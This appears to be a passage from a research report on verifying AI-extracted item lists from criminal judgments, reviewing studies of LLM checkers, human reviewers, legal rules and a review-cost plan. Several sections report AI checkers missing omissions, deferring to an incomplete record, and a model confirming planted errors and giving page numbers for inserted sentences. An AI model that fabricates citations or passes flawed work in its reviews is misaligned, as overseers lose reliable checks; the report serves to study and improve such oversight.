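The gains fit the attention explanation but don't prove it, since marking the gaps would make the task easier for any reader. GPT-4.1 mini still got about half of the task wrong with the gaps marked, so attention can't be the only cause.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may not notice when a list lacks one item of five. Checking legal extraction is even harder, because the judgment and the item list don't match line by line. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program would find every missing line in the test.

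A search in early December 2026 found no rerun of this test on newer models, but later work on other tasks found the same weakness. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an item belongs to a set with how well they list the whole set. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the judging score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and the listing score from 0.26 to 0.48, so the gap barely narrowed. False entries were also six to seven times easier to detect than missing ones. A review that mostly deletes wrong entries therefore still leaves the list incomplete.

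### Omissions in clinical notes

The most detailed study of checking for omissions is medical, so its detection rates don't carry over to court judgments. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined the kind of notes that AI tools draft from doctor-patient conversations. The researchers' company, Composo, builds tools for evaluating AI output.

The team listed the facts in transcripts of acted or invented consultations, prepared a complete note for each, and made flawed copies with one error each. In the main test, 293 copies lacked a fact and 202 had an added or altered one. A GPT model then checked a note against its transcript for problems. The team tried eight versions of this checker, varying whether they asked about missing facts as well as unsupported ones, whether they asked for a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether they asked once or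 eight times.

The score is how often the checker rated a flawed note below its complete counterpart, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Two of the versions rerun with a Gemini model scored above 0.95 on added or altered facts, and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

A real reviewer has no complete copy of the note to compare it with. When judging notes one at a time, the two versions that caught the most omissions flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete ones.

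Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy. None gave a checker that caught omissions reliably while flagging at most 10% of complete notes.

| Remedy | Result for omissions |
|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | Score rose by about 0.05, with more false alarms |
| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | Score rose by about 0.05, but the checker flagged fewer notes of both kinds |
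| Ask eight times and combine the answers | Score rose by about 0.04 |
| Reword the instruction to demand omissions | Detection rose from 13% to 26%, with 12% false alarms |
| Let software rewrite the instruction | No gain on new notes |

The tests of these remedies used short answers with reasoning turned off, to match what companies can afford to run. With reasoning on, one version's score rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of notes, so the five failures apply mainly to quick, cheap checks.

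Checking each fact separately worked better than asking whether anything was missing. The model first listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then looked for each one in the note and marked it present or absent. This scored 0.79 on the smaller set. Adding a list of facts to the old question had raised the score only from 0.57 to 0.63, so most of the gain came from requiring a separate answer for each fact.

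The results also depended on how the software used those answers. A note with 37 of 38 facts averages 97%, even if the missing fact is critical. Fox and colleagues therefore tried flagging a note if it lacked any fact graded critical. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, this method caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, compared with 7.6% when they used the average.

On the full set, the rule caught 24.6% of the flawed notes, with 2.7% false alarms, and cost $0.45 per note. A reasoning model given the same procedure in a single long prompt caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, for about $0.05 per note. On real notes from commercial products, the false-alarm rates rose to 22% and 44%, so an office would have to set thresholds using its own documents.

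Both methods almost always missed the error when a fact left out of one part of the note appeared in another. Of 57 such cases, one method flagged none and the other flagged four. The legal equivalent would be an output that mentions the power bank in its summary but omits it from the item list. A checker should therefore look for each item in the list itself, not anywhere in the output.

Checking facts one by one was also a poor way to find false items, because an invented fact can appear even when no true fact is missing. An office that uses this method still needs the quotation check.

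### Planted errors that models passed

Models can also miss obvious errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to review information that a person had extracted from ten documents on planning and health. They then planted 39 errors, such as wrong dates, swapped columns and random sentences, and asked it to review the information again. The model found two of them. It confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates as correct and gave page numbers for two of the random sentences. Because a model can invent a page number, it should not replace a quotation that a program can look up.

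In this small trial, the team gave a 2024 model five documents at a time with a single instruction. Asking a model to check one row against one passage would be a fairer test of what it can do.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 4,123 errors planted in 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese. The documents included contracts, tender notices and company research. To get credit, a model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the right kind of error. GPT-4o had the highest F1 score, at 48.3%. It found 67% of the errors, but 62% of its findings were wrong.

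Wrong totals were among the hardest errors to find. GPT-4o found 22% of the calculation errors and Qwen3-14B found 13%. One document gives the demand for artificial hip joints as 285,995 units, made up of 102,264, 173,303 and 1,042, but the last figure should be 10,428. Code would find this kind of error every time once the model had identified the numbers.

The results for missing information are consistent with the attention explanation. GPT-4o found 74% of the errors in which a number was missing from a sentence, as in "the area is square meters". It found 49% of those in which a usual detail was missing but the sentence still read normally, such as a price given without the change from the previous week. A shortened list of stolen goods is more like the second kind, since "a phone, a bicycle, a watch and a jacket" reads normally even if an item has been left out.

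These models are older, but even GPT-5 found only half of the errors, and it was tested only on a small English set. The best models were better at detecting the planted errors in the Chinese judgments of *AR-BENCH*, but a wrong charge appears in the text, where a model can check it, unlike a missing row.

### Why the second model should not see the first list

A checker may rely on other material it receives instead of reading the document. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) reports this in a test on internet standards, not legal files. Models had to notice that an answer cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. They saw extracts from both standards. In some runs they also saw an official-looking record of replacements, but the team had deleted half its entries. The table shows how many of the 24 faults with deleted entries the models caught.

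| Model | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Gemini found nearly every fault on its own, but almost none once it had a record that seemed conclusive. When warned that the record was incomplete, every model except Gemma again caught most of the faults it had missed with the record, though some false alarms also returned.

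An item list from another model is also an incomplete record that looks finished. The test doesn't prove that a checker would defer to it in the same way, but having the second model make its own list before anyone compares the two takes little effort.

### Two extractions of the same document

If two models list the items independently, a program can flag every item that appears on only one list. This helps less when the models miss the same items. Suppose models A and B each miss 100 of the 1,000 items in a set of judgments.

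| How the misses overlap | Only A missed | Only B missed | Both missed | Disagreements to check | Recall after checking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 90 | 90 | 10 | 180 | 99% |
| Correlated | 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 94% |
| Identical | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% |

If the misses are independent, the chance that both models miss an item is 10% × 10%, or 1%. In the second row, 60 of the items might be in handwriting that neither model can read. Six times as many items are then missing from both lists, though the reviewer may be reassured by having fewer than half as many disagreements to settle.

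The overlap between two lists can also give a misleading estimate of how many items both models missed. In the first row, each model finds 900 items and 810 are on both lists, so the method used earlier for answer keys gives the correct total, 900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000. In the second row, 860 are on both lists and the estimate is only 942. Since the lists together contain 940 items, the office would conclude that about two were missing, when 60 are.

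Two models from different developers are likely to share fewer mistakes than two runs of one model, but they will still share mistakes that come from the input. If the software that converts the document to text drops a page, neither model can find the items on it. Using different conversion software for the second model would remove that common cause.

Running one model several times catches errors that appear in only some runs, but not errors the model makes consistently, like those in the contract tests. In the clinical study, the checker gave the same verdict on the same note about 93% of the time.

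When the office combines runs to find missed items, it is better to keep everything that any run returns and then remove false items with the quotation check. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of finding the power bank in each of three independent runs. The chance that at least one run finds it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The chance that at least two do is only 35%, so a majority vote would do worse than a single run.

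Frequent disagreement doesn't mean that the combined list is complete, either. Stewart-Evans and colleagues extracted findings with two different sets of instructions for the same Claude model. In one document, the two runs together found 24 of the passages a person had marked, and only one passage was in both. Across all ten documents, the runs produced 26 and 47 relevant passages, compared with 206 from the person. Even with no overlap, the combined list would have had only 73, just over a third of the person's total.

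### A Korean design with fixed rules and human approval

*Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (Lee, 2026) combines several of these checks in a design for minor traffic cases, where South Korean prosecutors can request a fine without a full trial. Lee works for SLING AI, a Korean company.

The model reads police reports, breath test results and interview records, and extracts the factors that affect the sentence. It must attach the source text to each factor. A prosecutor sees each factor beside the highlighted passage, and every factor starts marked as not validated. Only those the prosecutor approves go to the program that applies the 2026 sentencing guidelines as fixed rules.

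Under the rules, for example, the basic fine for drunk driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.12% is 5 to 8 million won. If the aggravating factors outnumber the mitigating ones, the program moves the case to a higher range. If the driver has three or more similar convictions in the past five years, it recommends prison instead of a fine. If the approved facts contradict one another, the program stops and sends them back to the prosecutor.

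Lee has worked out the rules and sketched the screen, but hasn't yet built or tested the full system. The paper doesn't report how many factors the model would miss, whether the program applies the guidelines correctly to real cases, or how much time prosecutors would save. Lee says the calculated range would be free of hallucination, but even a correct calculation can give the wrong result if the model misses a fact. For example, if the model finds two of three earlier convictions and the prosecutor approves both, the program will calculate a fine when all three convictions would have led to a recommendation of prison.

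Unlike stolen goods, sentencing factors are known in advance because the guidelines list them. The screen could therefore show every factor, including those the model didn't find, and require the prosecutor to mark each one present or absent. Lee's printed example contains only a factor that the model found, so it isn't clear whether the design would do this.

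## Can human reviewers find what the model missed, and what must they check?

The Korean design has a prosecutor approve each fact, and most legal extraction systems likewise leave the last check to a person. One reason is responsibility, since a court can sanction a lawyer or overrule an official but can't do either to a program. People also know things that aren't in the input, such as what a witness said at the hearing. Some errors also pass every automatic check, such as a missed power bank in a judgment that states no total.

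Reviewers can correct an omission only if they notice it, which depends largely on whether they read the case document or just the model's output. The rules on using AI in legal work often don't specify which they must read.

### What the rules require

The main American guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in 2024. According to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), the opinion's two central duties for lawyers are to reasonably understand what an AI tool can and can't do and to verify its output. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier tests of the tool give a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

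Under the New York Unified Court System's order *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), in effect since 1 June 2026, lawyers may prepare court papers with AI and should not have to disclose it. The order includes a model rule, which each court may choose to adopt, requiring anyone who used AI to review the paper carefully and ensure that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". Their signature certifies that they did so.

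That wording fits invented citations better than missed items. If a lawyer files a list with the phone, bicycle, watch and jacket but not the power bank, nothing on the list is fabricated. A total of 1,970 yuan is riskier for the lawyer, because under an older rule a lawyer who signs a paper also certifies that it contains no false statement of material fact.

According to the New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, a bill in the New York legislature, A.8546, would require anyone who drafts a court paper with generative AI to attach an affidavit. The affidavit would disclose the use of AI and certify that a human had reviewed the source material and verified the generated content. Of these two checks, reviewing the source is the one that could reveal an item the model missed.

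China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, so the general rules of criminal procedure apply. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) apply to courts nationwide and treat AI as an aid to judges, who remain responsible for the decision. Prosecutors in Shandong follow a similar principle, 人主智辅 (roughly "people lead, AI assists"), according to Wang and Li (2026) in the prosecutors' own newspaper.

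Neither principle specifies which pages a prosecutor should read. Li Bin, a senior partner at a Beijing law firm, is more specific. She wants judges to review case details personally and not rely solely on AI summaries, according to an AI-generated summary that accompanies Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026).

Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law count as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware that they may trust the output too readily. An extraction tool that only prepares material for a human assessment may fall outside this class. Lawmakers postponed the start of these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

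### Why reading the output is not enough

Williams, who works for a New York appellate court and the University at Buffalo, argues that reviewing the output cannot protect against omissions. If the output omits an important precedent or fact, nothing in the text shows that it is missing, so a reviewer can discover the omission only by redoing the tool's work. Williams concludes that reviewing the output can't fulfil the duty "even in principle".

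He also objects that the rules require careful review without any evidence of where reviewers should focus. Reviewers would need to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them. Existing studies of legal AI mostly measure how often particular tools fail at one point in time.

Williams finds that institutions rely on policies, training and checklists in place of this evidence. He gives the example of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in a federal court in Mississippi. A law firm had a written policy that required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed documents with invented material. The policy did not specify how much verification the tool and the task needed.

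Lawyers' own tests can mislead them too. Williams describes a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then uses it to draft arguments from many long ones. The lawyer's experience with summaries gives her little reason to trust the tool with the new task. Likewise, a prosecutor who tries a model on ten short theft judgments has little reason to trust it with a 400-page fraud file.

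To find items the model left out of a list, a reviewer usually has to read the judgment. Sometimes the output contains a clue, such as a summary that mentions five stolen items above a table with four rows. Without one, a reviewer who reads the judgment and notes what was stolen has done most of the extraction by hand. If they do this for every file, the model saves little time.

Instead of redoing all the work, an office can read a random sample of judgments in full and estimate how many of the other lists are incomplete. Williams accepts this method for e-discovery, where lawyers search large collections for relevant documents and courts have accepted statistical evidence for over a decade. He attributes its success there to three conditions: the software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself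 a rate, such as the share of relevant documents found.

Williams argues that AI-drafted documents meet none of these conditions, but extraction meets at least two. The judgments are a fixed set, each list is either complete or not, and a person can find the right answer for one judgment in minutes. Whether a rate is good enough depends on the purpose. An office that screens thousands of old judgments for possible errors can accept that 2% of the lists are incomplete, but a prosecutor deciding whether to charge one person can't, because the rate doesn't show whether that person's list is incomplete. An office can therefore use sampling to decide whether to use a tool, but the prosecutor still has to read the judgment when a missed item could change the decision.

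### How many errors people catch

The most relevant experiment on human review comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. At least 13 physicians missed each flawed draft, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

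The errors included harmful omissions as well as false statements. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught both at about the same rate, whereas the model checkers were far worse at finding omissions than false statements. This suggests that people don't share the models' weakness with omissions, though four flawed drafts are too few for a precise comparison.

It also doesn't refute Williams. The physicians had the patient's message as well as the draft, and they knew from their training what a safe reply should include. A prosecutor can similarly notice that a record has no entry for voluntary surrender, because surrender is a standard question in a criminal case. But legal training wouldn't help a prosecutor notice that the record omits a power bank, because it gives them no reason to expect one.

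In other medical research, how well reviewers catch errors varies with the kind of error. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many speech-recognition errors are wrong words, which a doctor can see on the page. The paper also reports that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, because the reader has to recognise what is missing.

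A small audit of 50 AI-drafted hospital discharge notes found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that five of six doctors removed the invention, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The researchers also checked each of the six omissions against the notes that the same doctors had written by hand. In 21 of these 36 notes (58%), the doctor had left out the same item as the model.

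The researchers take this as a sign that the items weren't very important, which may be right. But it also suggests that people and models can overlook the same things. If that happens with stolen goods, a person's list will be less useful for finding the model's omissions than the list's overall accuracy suggests.

Human work is also an imperfect standard. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts. Doctors leave some details out on purpose, so not all of these are mistakes, but the notes would still be a poor reference for checking a model's output.

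### When reviewers start from the model's answer

People may also check less carefully when they begin with a finished draft. A Portuguese project may be an example. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o summarises companies' funding applications, each more than 50 pages long. The team compared the model's summaries with the reviewers' own. The average similarity was 0.77, out of a maximum of 1, on 50 past applications that reviewers had handled without AI. It was 0.99 on 11 current applications that they reviewed with the tool's help.

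Marques and colleagues treat the increase as an improvement in quality, but a simpler explanation is that reviewers kept the model's text almost unchanged. They may have checked it thoroughly and found nothing to correct, but the similarity could also be 0.99 if they had barely read the application. To find out, the team would have to remove information from some summaries and see whether reviewers restored it.

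In the user study of *JudgmentLens*, the software for lay readers of Chinese judgments, Chen and colleagues also had participants read a judgment with help from DeepSeek's chatbot. One participant said that the chatbot quickly gave a broad outline but might leave out details it treated as unimportant. When this participant returned to the judgment, the task had become "examining whether the AI's answer was true, not actively analyzing the case". Someone who reads a judgment this way will look for the items the model listed and may miss any it left out.

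Another participant didn't know what to ask the chatbot "because I did not know which points were important". This limits how well a reviewer can find omissions by questioning the model. A prosecutor would have to read the judgment to know to ask why the power bank isn't on the list.

### Lawyers and models on legal invoices

*Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) found that models did much better than people at checking legal invoices. Models and human reviewers checked 50 law firm invoices, some real and some synthetic, with 492 line items in all. Their task was to flag items that broke a client's billing rules, for example by combining several tasks in one entry or charging for clerical work. Nine experienced invoice reviewers provided the correct answers.

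| Reviewer | F-score for line items | Seconds per invoice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 6 |
| Experienced lawyers | 43% | 195 |
| Early-career lawyers | 40% | 258 |
| Experienced non-lawyers | 37% | 317 |

The weakest model beat the best human group. A human review cost more than $4 per invoice, while the most expensive model cost 13 cents.

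The study has an obvious conflict of interest because all five researchers work for Onit, which sells software for managing legal spending. The paper names no outside funder. The comparison also favored the models in some ways. The team refined each model's instructions through repeated tests, while the human reviewers had one pass with no revisions and lacked the background they would normally have about the case and the client.

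Some of the answers counted as correct were debatable. The nine experts largely agreed on which items to dispute but often disagreed about why. Their agreement on the reasons scored only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better still.

Even so, the gap is large enough that an office shouldn't assume a quick human review is more accurate than a model. The study tested how well reviewers applied rules to entries on the invoice in front of them, so it doesn't show whether they can find items that a model missed. It also gives no separate recall figures, so it isn't clear how many of the improper charges the lawyers overlooked.

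### Dividing the work between people and software

In a second Portuguese program, people and software worked together, with two sources for each field. The public filed about 80,000 claims, each with about 11 documents, for reimbursement of home improvements such as solar panels and new windows. Reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 points for each claim.

Marques and colleagues had GPT-4o extract details such as the invoice amount and the buyer's name from the documents. A program then compared them with what the applicant had typed into the form. If the two matched, the software marked the point "No Verification Needed". If an applicant claimed €1,323 and the invoice showed €1,254, it marked the point for a manual check. About 10% of the documents were in unsupported formats, and the software marked those for the reviewer to read by hand.

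In a test on 200 claims with about 7,000 fields, reviewers could skip the manual check for 76% of fields. The outputs were accurate 88% of the time, and most errors were minor or easy to spot. Cases where the system overlooked a real discrepancy were rare, though the paper's text gives no figure for them.

After the system went into use, reviewers' productivity rose by 20.1%. The gain was much smaller than 76% because reviewers still had other work to do on each claim. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so some of the change may have come from reviewers' growing experience or from differences between earlier and later claims.

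Reviewers who had helped develop the system liked it, and some experienced reviewers estimated time savings of up to 40%. Others lost confidence after a few errors, even though these were typically minor or false alarms. False alarms take time to dismiss, and a reviewer who stops trusting the system because of them may also ignore a correct warning. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted messages can also leave physicians with more editing.

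The Portuguese method suits some legal work. A program could compare the items in an indictment with those in the judgment and send every difference to a prosecutor. Some differences would be legitimate, such as cash that the court left out for lack of evidence, but others would be items the model had missed. The method works less well when the judgment is the only document, because there is nothing to compare the list with. The funding checklist was also fixed in advance, unlike a list of stolen goods.

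Another way to divide the work is to send people the documents for which the model's answers seem uncertain. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 5,000 artificial documents. GPT-4o was used to identify privileged documents, which a party may withhold from its opponent. It classified each document ten times, and if its answers varied too much, the document went to a lawyer.

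| Documents sent to a lawyer | Privileged documents wrongly released |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 8.3% |
| 12.4% | 5.1% |
| 23.7% | 3.2% |
| 47.9% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 0.4% |

Sending about a quarter of the documents to lawyers prevented about 60% of the wrongful releases. The exact rates are doubtful because Sinha and colleagues at Google define them as shares of the privileged documents but also report a recall of 74% for the model alone. If that recall is for privileged documents, the model missed 26% of them, not 8.3%. Like other methods that use repeated runs, this one also doesn't catch consistent errors. If a model misses the power bank in every run, no lawyer will see the judgment.

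*JudgmentLens* instead helps people read the source faster. Sixteen participants each read one theft judgment as a PDF and another in the software, which provides a summary, a timeline and links to the original passages. Each judgment had about 14,000 Chinese characters on 14 pages, and participants had to answer five questions about it.

| Measure | PDF | *JudgmentLens* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time | 14.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
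| Average score, out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.81 |

The time saving was statistically reliable, but the difference in scores could be due to chance. Participants also reported less effort and a better understanding with the software. Chen and colleagues had checked the generated facts and links by hand beforehand, so the study doesn't show whether readers would notice an omission in the summary. Readers given unchecked summaries might save the same four minutes but miss more.

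Participants distinguished between saving effort and relying on the result. When they ranked the three ways of reading for a decision with serious consequences, 11 put *JudgmentLens* first, five the plain PDF and none the PDF with the chatbot.

### Five ways to check an item list

The easiest check is to read only the output. A reviewer can spot an implausible value or an item that doesn't belong, and can check quotations against the judgment. This is a reasonable way to find false items, although software can do much of the work. It rarely reveals items the model missed.

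It is better for reviewers to read the judgment and write down each stolen item and its value before they open the model's list, so that the model's answers can't influence their own. The more reliable models that checked clinical notes worked in the same order.

In a blind second extraction, one person makes a full list without seeing the model's, and someone else settles the differences. This takes more time, but the person settling them has no stake in either list. The office also keeps a record of both lists and can use them to estimate how many items the model and the person both missed.

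Sampling means doing one of these full checks on randomly chosen judgments. It corrects few lists, but it lets the office estimate how many of the others are incomplete.

The last option is for reviewers to read the full judgment whenever the reported total is near a legal threshold. A missed item can only lower a total, so the most urgent cases are those just below a threshold, like the invented theft with a reported total of 1,970 yuan. This catches many of the errors with the greatest legal effect, but it can miss large omissions. If a model misses a laptop worth 9,000 yuan, the reported total may be far from the threshold.

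### A plan for 1,000 judgments

Numbers make the costs of these checks easier to compare. Suppose an office has used a model to list the stolen goods in 1,000 theft judgments. The calculation uses the following assumptions, several of which are guesses.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Items per judgment | 5 | As in the invented theft |
| Items the model misses | 5%, independently | Guess |
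| Time to read a judgment | 15 minutes | Lay readers of 14-page judgments |
| Time to read the output or compare it with another list | 2 minutes | Guess |
| Missed items found by a reviewer who sees the output first | 1 in 3 | Physicians' average for all planted errors |
| Missed items found by a reviewer who lists the items first | 9 in 10 | Guess |

The judgments contain 5,000 items, so the model misses 250 of them, spread over about 226 judgments. The time for a blind second extraction in the table below includes three minutes per judgment for another person to settle differences. The table is also based on the assumption that 120 judgments have a reported total just below the line.

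| Check | Hours | Missed items found | Missed items left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Output only | 33 | 0 | 250 |
| Output first, then judgment | 283 | 83 | 167 |
| Judgment first, then output | 283 | 225 | 25 |
| Blind second extraction | 333 | 225 | 25 |
| Full reading of 100 random judgments | 28 | 23 | 227 |
| Full reading of 120 judgments just below the line | 34 | 27 | 223 |

Reviewers who read the judgment before the model's list take the same time as those who read the list first, but they leave far fewer items missing. The size of this difference comes from the assumptions, and nobody has measured it for judgments. Still, an office has little reason to show reviewers the list first, since changing the order takes no extra work.

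The office can do better by combining the checks. Suppose half of the judgments state a total, and software compares each total with the sum of the model's list. This should expose about 113 incomplete lists. Perhaps another 37 won't match for other reasons, such as a court's addition error. If a reviewer needs five minutes to explain each of these 150 mismatches and always finds the missing items, this step recovers 125 of the 250 missed items in 12.5 hours.

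The reviewers then turn to the 500 judgments without a stated total, which contain the other 125 missed items. They start with the 60 whose reported total is just below the threshold, then read a random sample of 100 from the remaining 440.

| Step | Judgments | Hours | Missed items left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Explain mismatches with stated totals | 150 | 12.5 | 125 |
| Read those just below the line | 60 | 17 | 112 |
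| Read a random sample of the rest | 100 | 28 | 89 |
| Read all the others | 340 | 96 | 13 |

After the third step, the office has spent about 58 hours and can decide whether to continue. Under these assumptions, the reviewers will find missed items in about 21 of the 100 sampled judgments. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be roughly 13% to 30%, so between 45 and 105 of the 340 unread judgments probably have incomplete lists. That is too many for most legal purposes, and the office should read all 340. The whole plan then takes about 154 hours and leaves about 13 missed items, compared with 283 hours and 25 missed items if reviewers read everything and ignored the stated totals.

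If the model missed 1% of items instead of 5%, the reviewers would find omissions in only about four of the 100 sampled judgments. An office screening old cases might reasonably stop reviewing after this sample, but an office about to use every list in a charging decision should continue.

The result depends heavily on the guess that reviewers find nine in ten of the model's omissions. If people overlooked the same items as the model 58% of the time, as the doctors did in their discharge notes, the full plan would leave about 73 missed items instead of 13. Reading could also take much longer. At the lay readers' pace of roughly a page a minute, a 300-page case file would take five hours and 1,000 such files would take 5,000 hours. The office would then have to rely much more on samples and on comparisons between documents.

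An office can replace the guesses with its own figures with fairly little work. It can time its reviewers on the first 20 judgments and count how many omissions they find in the sample. To measure how many they overlook, it can delete a row from some lists it knows are complete, mix these with the others, and count how often reviewers notice. The office should tell reviewers about this test, but not which lists it changed, and it must restore the deleted rows before anyone uses the lists.
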